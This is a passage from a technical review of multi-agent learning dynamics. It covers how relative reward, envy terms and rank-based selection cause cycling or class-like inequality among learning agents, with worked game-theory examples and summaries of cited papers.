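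A trainer could change the rule so that an agent counted as losing when it fell below its peers' average. This would add comparison with peers, but it wouldn't reproduce the envy term. A larger step size multiplies the whole update, so agents move faster towards whatever earns the most reward, but an update of zero remains zero. The resting points therefore stay the same, although the agents might reach different ones. The envy term creates new resting points because it rewards agents that are behind for varying their choices.

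Population-based training comes closer in this respect, because only low-ranked agents have to try something new, while the leaders continue undisturbed, like Gros's upper class. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, lets an agent that has copied a better performer randomly alter the copied hyperparameters, the settings that control how it learns. *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020) describes a version that multiplies these settings by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.

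The resemblance is limited. If one of the altered settings controls exploration, a low-ranked agent is as likely to explore less as to explore more, but the envy term always pushes it to vary its choices. More importantly, the low-ranked agent first becomes a copy of a better one, whereas Gros's agents can only adjust their own strategies. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) also distinguishes agents that improve their own strategies in small steps from agents that copy a strategy outright.

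Copying quickly erodes the advantage of the upper class in the crowding game. In the run with ε = 0.8, 20 upper-class agents score about 0.72 each and 80 lower-class agents about 0.42. Suppose the trainer replaces 20 of the lower-class agents with copies of the upper-class ones. Each upper-class option now has two regular users, which costs each of them 0.30. The lower class has shrunk by a quarter, so it crowds these options slightly less, but the original upper-class agents still end up with at most 0.49. (The new score is 0.25v + 0.24, where v is the value of the option and can't exceed 1.)

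Bouteiller and colleagues note that the replicator equation also describes a large population whose members imitate the fittest, but p_i is then the share of the population that uses strategy i. Such a population can be in equilibrium only when all surviving strategies earn the same, because any strategy that earned less than the average would lose users. A lasting gap in scores between two groups is therefore impossible there, but it is possible in Gros's model because each agent applies the equation only to its own options. An agent can then earn less than its peers indefinitely without having a better move.

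Population-based training doesn't reach this ideal, because it copies at intervals and agents keep learning in between. If the intervals are long, an upper and a lower class could form again after each round of copying, with different members. But a fixed lower class is unlikely, because no agent stays at the bottom for long. Copying can discard agents that would have done better later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the method as greedy and says this can reduce performance late in training.

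### No direct test of the envy model

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on Gros's reward and checked whether they form classes. One of the closest papers, *neuralFOMO* (2025), measures envy-like preferences in language models, partly by asking whether they agree with statements such as that another model's success makes them work harder. Its experiments test how existing models respond to comparison, without training a population on it.

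Other researchers include information about peers' outcomes in the rewards of learning agents to encourage cooperation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents cannot observe one another's rewards, so each estimates how its peers are doing from what it would have earned in their position. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) adjusts such comparisons for agents with unequal abilities or opportunities, since a difference in reward need not reflect a difference in behaviour. Neither study was designed to test whether identical agents separate into classes.

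A direct test could be small, since ten agents with ten options were enough to produce an upper class of two and a lower class of eight in *Collective strategy condensation*. An experimenter could train ten small networks on the same game with NeuRD, standard policy gradient and Q-learning, each with and without the factor p_i. If comparison alone creates classes, they should appear with or without p_i. If the analysis above is right, NeuRD should produce them only with p_i, and Q-learning should stop producing them once the agents explore enough.

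## When relative reward and rank-based selection make training cycle

Relative reward can destabilise training in games that contain a cyclic contest, where every choice loses to some other. Under absolute reward, a shared interest may keep the agents' choices stable despite that contest. Rewarding each agent with its own score minus the other's removes the shared interest and leaves only the contest.

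### What a score difference removes from a game

Take a game in which two agents have the same options, and let A be its payoff matrix. An agent that picks option i against a rival's j scores A_ij, and the rival scores A_ji. If each agent's reward is its lead, the new payoff matrix is A − Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. Any such matrix splits into two parts:

A = (A + Aᵀ)/2 + (A − Aᵀ)/2

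The first part adds the same amount to both agents' scores, so it represents their shared interest. In the second part, one agent gains exactly what the other loses. Subtracting the rival's score from an agent's own cancels the first part and doubles the second.

For example, suppose two agents choose rock, paper or scissors. If they choose the same one, each scores 2. Otherwise the winner scores 1 and the loser −1. Under absolute reward, both choosing rock is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to paper would win but score only 1. The same holds for paper and scissors.

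Now suppose each agent's reward is its own score minus w times its rival's score. The reward is then 2(1 − w) for matching, 1 + w for winning and −(1 + w) for losing.

| Weight w | Match | Win | Loss | What learning does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | Settles on a shared choice |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | −1.33 | Threshold |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.67 | −1.67 | Spirals outward |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | Circles in a closed loop |

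When w exceeds 1/3, winning earns a higher reward than matching, and the matching equilibria disappear. The only equilibrium left is to choose each option a third of the time. In the Cournot example, the reward was an agent's own score plus ε times its lead over the average. With two agents, that corresponds to w = ε/(2 + ε), so an envy weight of ε = 1 reaches the threshold.

The last column of the table assumes that an agent learns by the replicator equation against a copy of itself that always has the same strategy. The product of its three probabilities is largest at the equal mix and falls as the strategy moves away. The logarithm of that product changes at the rate

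2(1 − w) · (1 − 3Σp_i²)

The sum Σp_i² is 1/3 at the equal mix and larger everywhere else, so when w is below 1, the product shrinks and the strategy moves outward. When w = 1, the product stays constant and the strategy stays on a loop, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

Below w = 1/3, the outward path ends at one of the matching equilibria. Above w = 1/3, the agent plays rock almost all the time, then paper, then scissors, and each stay lasts (3 − w)/(3w − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 2.3 times as long at w = 2/3. Two agents that learn separately also drift away from the equal mix if they start near it, and at first their strategies become more alike as they do.

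An observer would not see this instability in the agents' own scores. While an agent and its copy both play rock, each scores close to 2, as it would under absolute reward. Their scores dip to about 1 each time they switch to the next option, then recover. An outside opponent that knew their current choice could beat them in every round.

### How many rivals enter the comparison

Larger groups weaken the effect. Suppose N agents each pick one option and play it against every other agent, and each agent's reward is its total score minus the group's average. The effective weight on each rival's score is then w = 1/(N − 1), which is 1 with two agents, 1/2 with three and 1/3 with four.

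With five agents, the matching equilibria remain. If all five choose rock, each scores 8. If one switches to paper, it wins four matches and scores 4, while each of the others scores 6 − 1 = 5. The agent that switched is last, so neither a reward for its lead nor a reward for its rank would encourage the change. Spite is less effective in larger groups for the same reason, since the spiteful agent loses points in every match while each of the others loses points in only one.

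Some ways of comparing agents undo this protection. If the reward depends on who won each match, as in much self-play, w is 1 in every match, regardless of population size.

### Games that comparison cannot make cyclic

The relative version of the two-agent crowding game has no cycle, because the crowding penalty belongs entirely to the shared part of the reward, which cancels when the agents' rewards are compared. Each agent therefore does best by choosing the more valuable option, whatever its rival does.

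Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) show in *Pure strategy equilibria in symmetric two-player zero-sum games* that a game that pays the difference in scores has an equilibrium in pure strategies unless, for every option, there is another that scores higher against it. They call the exceptions generalised rock-paper-scissors games.

If no option beats a given option, two agents that both choose it are in equilibrium, because their scores are equal and neither can get ahead by switching. If every option loses to some other option, two agents that make the same choice are never in equilibrium, because either could take the lead by switching. Different choices can't be an equilibrium either, because a game of this kind has a pure equilibrium only if it has one in which both agents make the same choice.

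A game with only two options passes the test, because two options cannot both beat each other. Rock-paper-scissors passes if the designer adds a fourth option that beats the other three. Duersch and colleagues also prove that a finite game passes if its options can be ordered so that an agent's lead has a single peak, whatever the rival picks.

They identify a large family of safe games, in which an agent's score has the form

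f(own choice) + g(rival's choice) + a(both choices)

where a is the same for both agents. Subtraction removes a, and the agent's best choice no longer depends on its rival's. The two-firm market belongs to this family, because the only term that involves both outputs is −q₁q₂, which reduces both firms' profits equally. The family also includes standard models of public goods, shared resources and contests in which players spend money to win a prize.

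In a potential game, a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its choice. Crowding games are potential games, which is why agents that improve their choices one at a time eventually stop changing them. Duersch and colleagues show that a symmetric two-player game is a potential game exactly when its relative version is. Rewarding two agents on the difference between their scores therefore can't turn a potential game into a cyclic one. The matching game above was not a potential game even under absolute reward, because it already contained rock-paper-scissors.

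Schaffer's theory of spite depends on the same test, so a generalised rock-paper-scissors game has no pure strategy that is stable in Schaffer's sense. Selection for relative performance therefore cannot settle on a spiteful outcome in these games.

### Why learners keep moving in a pure contest

Cycling also occurs in games other than rock-paper-scissors and under learning rules other than the replicator equation. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of rules called "follow the regularised leader". An agent adds up what each option would have earned so far and favours the options with the highest totals. A penalty, called the regulariser, stops the agent from putting all its probability on the leading option too quickly. One choice of penalty gives the replicator equation, and another gives a form of gradient ascent.

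They prove that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The proof follows the differences between the options' accumulated totals and has three steps:

1. What an option pays depends on the rival's strategy but not on the agent's own. As a result, a cloud of starting points may change shape as the agents learn, but its volume stays the same, so it can't shrink to a single point.
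2. Another quantity stays constant along each path and keeps the path within bounds. For rock-paper-scissors against a copy, it corresponds to the product of the three probabilities.
3. A theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 says that paths which preserve volume and stay within bounds must keep returning.

The result still holds if the two agents use different penalties, and it extends to networks of agents that play zero-sum games in pairs. It doesn't cover Gros's reward, in which the factor p_i makes an option's payoff depend on the agent's own strategy.

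The agents abandon any option that no equilibrium uses and keep moving among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure. The four-option game above meets this condition because its only equilibrium is the option that beats all the others.

These theorems assume that agents adjust continuously, but real programs adjust in steps, which makes the equilibrium even less stable. The stepwise counterpart of the replicator equation is the multiplicative weights update, which multiplies each option's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its payoff. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that in games with a fully mixed equilibrium, this rule moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. They extend the argument to other regularisers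 and to step sizes that shrink over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proves that the stepwise rule behaves differently from the continuous one, contrary to what some researchers had expected.

Gradient descent can spiral away from an equilibrium because a small straight step from a point on a circle, taken in the direction of travel, lands slightly outside the circle. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) plot gradient descent on matching pennies with a step size of 0.15. At this size, each step moves the pair of strategies about 4% further from the equilibrium until one of them reaches the boundary. They prove that after some finite time, at least one player is always using a pure strategy.

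### Why the average can settle when current play does not

Many convergence results for learning in zero-sum games apply to the average of all strategies played so far. Suppose an agent plays rock for 100 rounds, then paper for 100, then scissors for 100. Its average strategy is the equilibrium of one-third each, although an opponent could have predicted nearly every move.

For the replicator equation, the connection follows from one line of algebra. The logarithm of p_i changes at the rate u_i − ū, so over a period of length T

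average of (u_i − ū) = [log p_i(T) − log p_i(0)] / T

On a closed loop, the logarithms stay within fixed limits, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. The average payoffs of all the options against the rival's average strategy therefore approach the same value. In rock-paper-scissors, only the equal mix makes all three options equally good, so the rival's long-run average must be the equal mix.

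Outward spirals can also satisfy this condition if they slow down in the right way. In matching pennies, Bailey and Piliouras find that each rotation takes longer than the one before. An agent's total shortfall against its best fixed choice grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round tends to zero. The average strategies therefore converge to the exact equilibrium, although the current strategies never do.

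The matching game at w = 2/3 has no such guarantee, because the probabilities of unused options fall so fast that the right-hand side doesn't vanish. Each stay lasts 2.3 times as long as the last, so the latest stay makes up 57% of all training by the time it ends. The average therefore keeps swinging between the options too.

If the average strategy converges, a trainer can use it by saving past versions of the agent and picking one at random for each game. Averaging the weights of their neural networks may not produce the average strategy. If the trainer deploys only the latest version, it will play whatever strategy it had when training stopped.

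### Making current play settle

Exploration is one remedy for cycling. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* proves that in two-player zero-sum games and networks of them, Q-learning converges exponentially fast to a single outcome, at a rate proportional to the amount of exploration. However, the agents settle where their exploration balances their rewards, which is generally not the exact Nash equilibrium. Less exploration brings them closer to the equilibrium but slows convergence. If some agents don't explore at all, limit cycles remain possible.

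In the matching game, small departures from the equal mix shrink to zero once the temperature τ exceeds 2(1 − w)/3. This threshold is about 0.22 at w = 2/3 and zero at w = 1, where any exploration is enough. A pure contest is therefore easier to stabilise than a game in which agents still have some incentive to match, because that incentive pushes them away from the equal mix.

Another remedy is to change the learning rule so that agents anticipate the next payoff. "Optimistic" methods usually do this by counting the latest payoff twice and subtracting the one before it. In effect, they assume that the recent trend will continue, which turns the outward path inward. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proves that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games. The "last iterate" is the agent's current strategy, as opposed to its average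 strategy.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have studied how quickly this can happen. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) shows how, in a large family of games, to turn one learning method into a new one whose current strategy is the running average of the original's strategies. Guarantees about the average then apply to current play. When agents learn what reward every option would have given, the error in a two-player zero-sum game falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

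Agents usually learn only the reward of the action they took. For this case, the same paper achieved an error that falls as T^(−1/5), improving on earlier rates of T^(−1/6) and T^(−1/8). *The Harder Path* (2026) then proved that no method in which agents learn independently from their own rewards can guarantee a rate better than T^(−1/4), and gave a method that attains this rate up to logarithmic factors. Current play is therefore harder to stabilize than average play, which can converge at T^(−1/2). *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) closes this gap in the dependence on T for agents that also see their opponent's actions.

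| What an agent observes | Error in current play | Extra rounds to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff of every option | 1/T | 10 times |
| Its own reward and the rival's action | T^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Its own reward only | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |

The papers measure error in somewhat different ways, so the table is only a rough comparison. But it suggests that letting agents observe their opponents' actions could greatly reduce the computing needed for training. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), the best attainable rate is still not fully understood even for simple two-player zero-sum games. The rates in the table apply only to a pure difference between two agents' scores, not to intermediate cases such as w = 2/3.

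### Selection by rank

Rank-based selection can cause cycling for a different reason, even when the reward contains no comparison and the game has a stable equilibrium. In the Hawk-Dove game from the previous section, suppose a share p of a large population always plays hawk and the rest always play dove. A hawk averages 2 − 4p points and a dove 1 − p, so they do equally well when one-third of the population are hawks. Hawks do better than doves when they are rarer than that, and worse when they are more common.

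After each generation, a program copies some of these agents and discards others according to their average scores. The agents themselves don't learn. The following results are for four selection rules, each applied to a population that starts with 30% hawks.

| Selection rule | Percentage of hawks in successive generations |
|---|---|
| Copies in proportion to score (plus 3, to keep it positive) | 30.0, 30.6, 31.0, 31.4, approaching 33.3 |
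| Keep the best half and copy each agent once | 30, 60, 20, 40, 0 |
| Replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth | 30, 50, 30, 50, and so on |
| Copies fall evenly with rank, from two for the best to none for the worst | 30, 51, 26, 45, 20, 37, 14 |

Under proportional selection, the population approaches the equilibrium because the pressure to change weakens as hawks' and doves' scores converge. Rank-based selection doesn't weaken in this way. At 30% hawks, a hawk scores 0.8 and a dove 0.7, but every hawk ranks above every dove, just as it would with a much larger lead. The program therefore makes so many copies of hawks that the population overshoots the equilibrium.

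Keeping the best half eliminates the hawks after four generations. The population then stays at all doves unless something reintroduces a hawk, even though this is not an equilibrium, since a single hawk among doves would earn 2 points to their 1. Replacing the worst fifth, which resembles the copying step in population-based training, makes the population alternate indefinitely between two mixes of hawks and doves. The population can't settle either when the number of copies falls evenly from the best rank to the worst. A share of hawks just below one-third jumps to about 56% in the next generation, and a share just above one-third drops to about 11%.

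Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, built on their 2000 work by studying simple games in which proportional selection reaches a stable mixture of strategies. They replaced proportional selection with truncation selection, linear ranking, tournaments, and the (μ,λ) and (μ+λ) methods, which keep a fixed number of the best agents as parents. None of these reached the mixture. Depending on the method, the population ended in cycles, in chaos or at a resting point with no justification in game theory.

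The exception was Boltzmann selection, which gives each agent a number of copies proportional to e^(β × score), where β is the selection pressure. It reached the mixture if β was low enough, and otherwise produced cycles or chaos. In the Hawk-Dove game above, small disturbances die away when β is below 3. At β = 3, an agent with one point more gets about 20 times as many copies. Because the number of copies depends on the size of the score difference, selection weakens near the equilibrium, and the population settles there unless β is high enough to cause overshooting.

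These results hold only when an agent's score depends on what the rest of the population does. If each agent works alone on its own copy of a task, the best agent stays the best however common it becomes, and ranking selects it. The games studied also had stable mixtures under proportional selection, unlike zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors.

Luck in the scores weakens the effect of ranking. Suppose the program repeatedly draws two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score. With exact scores, this gives the same shares as the last row of the table. If each score also includes independent, normally distributed luck, a hawk with a tiny advantage near the equilibrium beats a dove only slightly more than half the time, so a tiny advantage no longer causes a large change in the shares. Small disturbances die away if the luck has a standard deviation above about 0.19 points.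 A trainer who averages over many games to measure each agent more accurately could therefore bring the cycling back. Lazear and Rosen's tournaments similarly lost their equilibrium when luck mattered too little.

Tǐno, Chong and Yao (2012), in *Complex Co-Evolutionary Dynamics*, later questioned how literally to take the reported chaos. They point out that such studies usually assume an infinite population. Under most of the rank-based rules, a population exactly at the equilibrium stays there, but a slightly different one jumps far away. A tiny rounding error can therefore produce a path that no true solution of the equations follows. They prove that, as a result, simulations of an infinite population are not guaranteed to represent even a very large finite one. This weakens the evidence for chaos, but the jump still prevents the population from settling.

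Truncation can also use a fixed score instead of a fixed fraction. *Linear Programming for Computing Equilibria Under Truncation Selection* (2025) analyses a rule under which every agent above a threshold survives and reproduces equally. In general, the population doesn't converge to a Nash equilibrium under this rule either. It stops at any mixture in which all surviving types clear the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 in the Hawk-Dove game above, a population with up to 37.5% hawks doesn't change, but a population with 40% hawks loses all of them at once. An agent's survival depends only on its own score, so this rule isn't rank-based. It avoids the repeated overshooting, but the starting population largely determines the result.

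### Winning more without getting better

Cycling is especially hard to notice when agents are measured only against each other. Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, distinguishes an agent's objective fitness, which depends only on the agent, from its subjective fitness, which depends on the opponents it meets. Selecting on subjective fitness improves agents only if their objective fitness rises with it.

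Watson and Pollack tested this in 2001 with a task so simple that they could always check the objective fitness. Each agent was a number between 0 and 100, and higher was better. Noble summarises the results in *Co-evolutionary Design II*. Two populations of 25 evolved against each other, and each agent's fitness came from contests with 15 members of the other population. Both populations reached the maximum.

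When each agent met only one opponent, progress became unreliable. The populations periodically "disengaged", meaning that contests no longer showed which agents were better. If every member of one population beats every member of the other, for example, all the winners have the same record, and so do all the losers. Selection then cannot favor better agents within either population, so the agents change at random.

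Watson and Pollack next gave each agent ten numbers, all of which should be high. When the number on which two agents differed most decided each contest, the populations improved only a few numbers at a time and produced no good all-rounders. When the number on which they were most similar decided it, agents could beat one another in a cycle. Two numbers are enough to show how:

| Agent | Numbers | Total | Beats |
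|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 and 5 | 9 | E |
| D | 1 and 6 | 7 | C |
| E | 2 and 4 | 6 | D |

C and D are closest on their second number, where D leads by 6 to 5, so D wins. D and E are closest on their first, where E leads by 2 to 1, so E wins. A program that always replaced an agent with one that beat it could go from C to D to E, and the agent's total would fall from 9 to 6 even though each replacement had won. C would then beat E, because it is higher on both numbers, and the cycle could start again. In Watson and Pollack's experiment, this kind of selection pushed objective fitness down further than chance alone would explain.

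The remedies are meant to make results against opponents more informative. One is to compare agents' results against each opponent separately and keep an agent unless another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Noble and Watson found that this worked better than ordinary coevolution for evolving poker strategies. Another remedy, meant to prevent disengagement, is to reward opponents for distinguishing good agents from bad ones instead of for being as difficult as possible. For a similar purpose, PopuLoRA gives teachers no reward for problems that no student solves.

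Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, added a reference opponent that changed only when the population met set criteria. Each agent's fitness combined its results against this opponent with its average result against the current population. In rock-paper-scissors, they measured distance from the equal mix by KL divergence, which is zero at the equilibrium. An evolutionary method without the reference opponent moved slightly further away, from about 0.079 to 0.088. With the reference opponent, the distance fell to about 0.0005.

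The advantage was much smaller in larger games. With 100 options, the distance fell from about 0.011 to 0.004, but with 1,000 options it hardly changed. Shi and colleagues describe their method as the only one that performed well across all the games they tested. However, an optimistic gradient method came closer to the equilibrium with three options, and a method called PSRO came closer with 1,000. PSRO keeps a growing collection of past strategies and calculates how to mix them.

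## Whether absolute reward avoids inequality and instability

Gros's 100 identical agents earned between 0.57 and 0.88 without envy, so absolute reward doesn't guarantee equality. In that model, comparison leaves no agents in the middle of the range, so a gap separates the groups. In other games, absolute reward alone produces more inequality, including full rankings of identical agents and, in small groups, two separate levels of reward.

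### Pecking orders in the game of Chicken

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on Chicken, a form of Hawk-Dove, with these payoffs (the agent's own score first):

| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays hawk | −10, −10 | 5, −2 |
| Agent plays dove | −2, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does best by playing the opposite of what the other plays, hawk against dove and dove against hawk, so a pair has two pure equilibria, each favouring the agent that plays hawk. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent plays hawk 38% of the time and averages −0.77. The two agents' average reward is higher in the pure equilibria, at 1.5, but the agent that plays dove gets −2, which is less than it would average in the mixed equilibrium.

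The experiment used 300 populations of six agents. Each agent had its own neural network and learned from its own score using PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. In every episode, the program paired the agents at random and showed each one only its rival's identity. Rachum and colleagues called one agent dominant over another if, in their games together, its rate of playing hawk was more than 55 percentage points higher.

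The populations settled into 248 distinct hierarchies. Of these, 231 were strict orders from top to bottom, and 17 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Strict orders would be rare if each pair settled its contest independently and by chance, because they make up only 720 of the 32,768 possible patterns among six agents. They may be common here because each agent uses a single network against all its rivals, so success with hawk against one may make it more likely to play hawk against the others.

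Chance seems to determine which agent ends up on top. If all 720 possible rankings without ties were equally likely, 300 populations would produce about 245 different rankings.

If every agent keeps to its role, an agent that dominates k of its five rivals averages 1.4k − 2 points per game. In a strict pecking order, the rewards from bottom to top are therefore −2, −0.6, 0.8, 2.2, 3.6 and 5. This is very unequal, but the six levels are evenly spaced with one agent on each, so there is no upper and lower class. Gros's run with an envy weight of 0.8 ended with only two levels.

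The agents' strategies also differ. Gros's agents can't recognise one another, and the whole lower class plays one mixed strategy, whereas an agent in the middle of a pecking order plays hawk against some rivals and dove against others.

Hierarchies could persist after most of their members were replaced. Rachum and colleagues moved some trained agents into a new population and filled the remaining places with untrained ones. Each newcomer took over the identity number of a former member, so the trained agents treated it as they had treated that member. With two trained agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the dominance relationships among the newcomers matched the original hierarchy, compared with 50% expected by chance. A trainer who replaced the lowest-ranked agent with an untrained one might therefore find that the newcomer also ended up at the bottom.

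Relative reward could remove this hierarchy, but every agent would score badly. Suppose each agent's reward is its own score minus w times its rival's. Against a hawk, playing dove then gives −2 − 5w and playing hawk gives −10 + 10w, so playing hawk is better once w exceeds 8/15. Every agent then plays hawk and scores −10. Rewarding the score difference in each game sets w = 1, which would have this effect. Rewarding an agent's lead over the average of all six gives an effective w of only 0.2, so the hierarchy would survive.

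### Two levels of reward without comparison

Pecking orders depend on agents recognizing their rivals. Rachum and colleagues repeated the training but sometimes replaced the rival's identity with a random number. The more often they did this, the weaker dominance became.

Agents can still be unequal when they can't recognize one another. Suppose six agents can't tell their rivals apart, and two always play hawk while four always play dove. Each hawk meets one hawk and four doves and averages (−10 + 20)/5 = 2. Each dove meets two hawks and three doves and averages −0.8. A dove that switched to hawk would get −1, and a hawk that switched to dove would get −0.4, so no agent gains by changing. The equilibrium is stratified, with a gap of 2.8 between hawks and doves, although no agent's reward contains a comparison. Rachum and colleagues report how strong dominance was in the runs without reliable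 recognition but not what the agents earned, so it is unclear whether any population reached this outcome.

The gap exists because the group is small. With N agents and the same payoffs, it can't exceed 15/(N − 1), which is 0.025 for about 600 agents. This fits the equal rewards of hawks and doves in the simulations by Bouteiller and colleagues, which had 200,000 agents. Gros's gap doesn't close in this way as the population grows, which is better evidence for an effect of envy than the existence of two levels alone.

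Theory shows that learners do reach such an outcome in a similar game. *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) studies agents that repeatedly choose whether to enter a market. An agent that stays out earns v, and one that enters earns v + r(c − m), where m is the number of entrants and c is the market's capacity, so each extra entrant lowers that payoff by r. For example, with six agents, v = r = 1 and c = 2.5, two agents enter and earn 1.5 each, while the other four stay out and earn 1 each. A third entrant would earn only 0.5.

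Duffy and Hopkins analysed a simple learner whose tendency to choose an action grows by the payoff it brings. They proved that, except for special values of c such as whole numbers, a group of these learners ends up with probability one in a pure equilibrium, where some agents always enter and the rest never do. This sorting is milder than the inequality in Chicken. In the example, all six agents would earn 1 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, so sorting benefits the entrants and leaves the others no worse off.

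Sorting can take a long time. In experiments with people, Duffy and Hopkins found that players who saw only their own payoffs began to sort towards the end of 100 rounds. Those who saw every other player's choices sorted much sooner, which the learning models had not predicted. In *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*, Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026) derived equations for a large group of reinforcement learners and found that the average number of entrants approaches capacity faster than individual agents sort. A trainer who watched only the total number of entrants could conclude that training had finished while the agents were still dividing into two groups.

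### Advantages that come from learning first

Agents can also become unequal because one learns sooner than the others. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes agents with identical abilities that gather apples and can tag rivals to remove them for a while. It compares maps on which a territory is easy or hard to defend. Where walls left a territory with a single entrance, the first agent that learned to keep others out took most of the reward for a long time, and on one map the others never caught up. Where exclusion was difficult, learning first gave no such advantage.

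In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) gave two groups of simulated commuters different learning rates and rewarded each commuter only for keeping its own travel time short. In one of their road networks, the groups have equal travel times in equilibrium before and after a planner adds a new link, so any difference between them must come from learning. Across their simulations, groups that learned faster gained more from new routes before the others adapted. Because these agents were not identical, the result is weaker evidence about Gros's claim than the pecking orders are, but it matters to anyone who trains agents with different settings.

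### Why gradual learning settles in a crowding game

Absolute reward has a better record on stability, at least in crowding games. They are potential games, and if n_i agents use option i, the function that tracks each agent's gains is

Φ = Σ_i [v_i · n_i − κ · n_i(n_i − 1)/2]

An agent that moves from option i to option j changes Φ by

(v_j − κn_j) − (v_i − κ(n_i − 1))

where n_i and n_j are the numbers before the move. This is exactly the agent's own gain. In the two-agent game with options worth 1.0 and 0.9, Φ is 1.7 if both agents pick the better option, 1.5 if both pick the poorer one and 1.9 if they separate. An agent that leaves the shared 1.0 option raises its own score from 0.7 to 0.9, and Φ rises by the same 0.2.

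If agents move one at a time and only when they gain, Φ rises with every move. There are finitely many arrangements, so the agents must eventually stop. They may not stop where their total score is highest, because Φ counts each collision once, while both agents lose κ.

The same argument covers agents with mixed strategies. Under the replicator equation, the expected value of Φ rises at a rate equal to the sum, over all agents, of the variance of each agent's payoffs across its options. It therefore keeps rising until the agents reach a rest point.

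Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved a similar result for learning in discrete steps. Their rule has the same form as the one in Gros's simulations, and each agent may have its own learning rate. The expected potential improves at every step until the agents reach a resting point. If the resting points are isolated and every option starts with a nonzero probability, the agents reach a Nash equilibrium.

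The proof requires the factor multiplying each probability to be positive whatever the agents do. In Gros's game, 100 agents on the worst option would each get −29.7, so the constant added to the payoffs would have to exceed 29.7, but Gros used 20. The simulations still settled, having started from widely spread strategies, far from that case. They also settled with envy, although the envy term depends on other agents' rewards in a way that Φ doesn't capture.

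### Steps that are too large

Palaiopanos and colleagues also studied the exponential form of multiplicative weights, a small change to the learning rule that removes the guarantee. Two agents chose between two identical options, and sharing an option doubled its cost. With a very large step size, a cost difference of only half a point was enough for a single update to cut the odds of choosing the costlier option by a factor of about 150.

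If both agents started with the same strategy, they almost always ended up in a cycle. Each picked the first option about 14.5% of the time, then 85.5%, then 14.5% again. They collided in about 75% of rounds, compared with 50% for random choice. This is a milder form of the cycle in which both agents keep switching options at the same time. When one option carried a larger penalty than the other, an even larger step could produce chaos, in which strategies never settle into a regular cycle and some paths repeatedly come together and separate.

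Two agents are unlikely to stay in step like this in practice. If one starts even slightly more likely to choose the first option, every update increases the difference until the two settle on separate options. This ends the cycle, but it also makes otherwise identical agents unequal.

That escape closes in a very large population, where no agent noticeably affects the crowding it experiences. All agents then face the same payoffs and can overshoot together. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, analysed such a population choosing between two identical roads, where the cost of a road grows as the p-th power of the number of drivers. An even split is stable if

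(learning rate) × N^p < 2^(p+1)/p

approximately, where N is the number of drivers. Beyond this limit, the population swings between the two roads. As the step grows, nearly everyone takes one road and then nearly everyone takes the other, and the average cost approaches 2^p times the best possible, which is twice for p = 1 and eight times for p = 3.

For p = 1, doubling the population halves the largest safe learning rate. A rate that works in a small trial could therefore cause swings in a larger one, even if the reward stays the same. Piliouras and colleagues also found chaos under projected gradient descent, so the problem isn't specific to multiplicative rules. In their example, the average difference in cost between the roads went to zero over time, so a trainer who looked only at long-run averages would miss the swings.

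Rachum and colleagues saw something similar in preliminary experiments with higher learning rates. Agents held one rank for several generations and then moved to another, but the hierarchy remained.

### When information is out of date

Smaller steps don't always help. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated 100 Q-learners choosing among three routes, each rewarded only according to its own travel time. The game is a version of Braess's paradox, in which every driver has an incentive to take a shortcut, but all of them are slower as a result. If everyone takes the shortcut, which is the Nash equilibrium, each driver's travel time is 2. If half take each of the other two routes, it is 1.5.

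The agents moved gradually towards the shortcut, left it suddenly in large numbers, and then drifted back. This happened at learning rates of 0.7 and 0.01, with longer cycles at 0.01. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to delay. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the route it has just taken, so its estimates for the others may be out of date, a problem the replicator equation leaves out. When the researchers let agents update the estimates for all routes at the same speed, the cycles could disappear.

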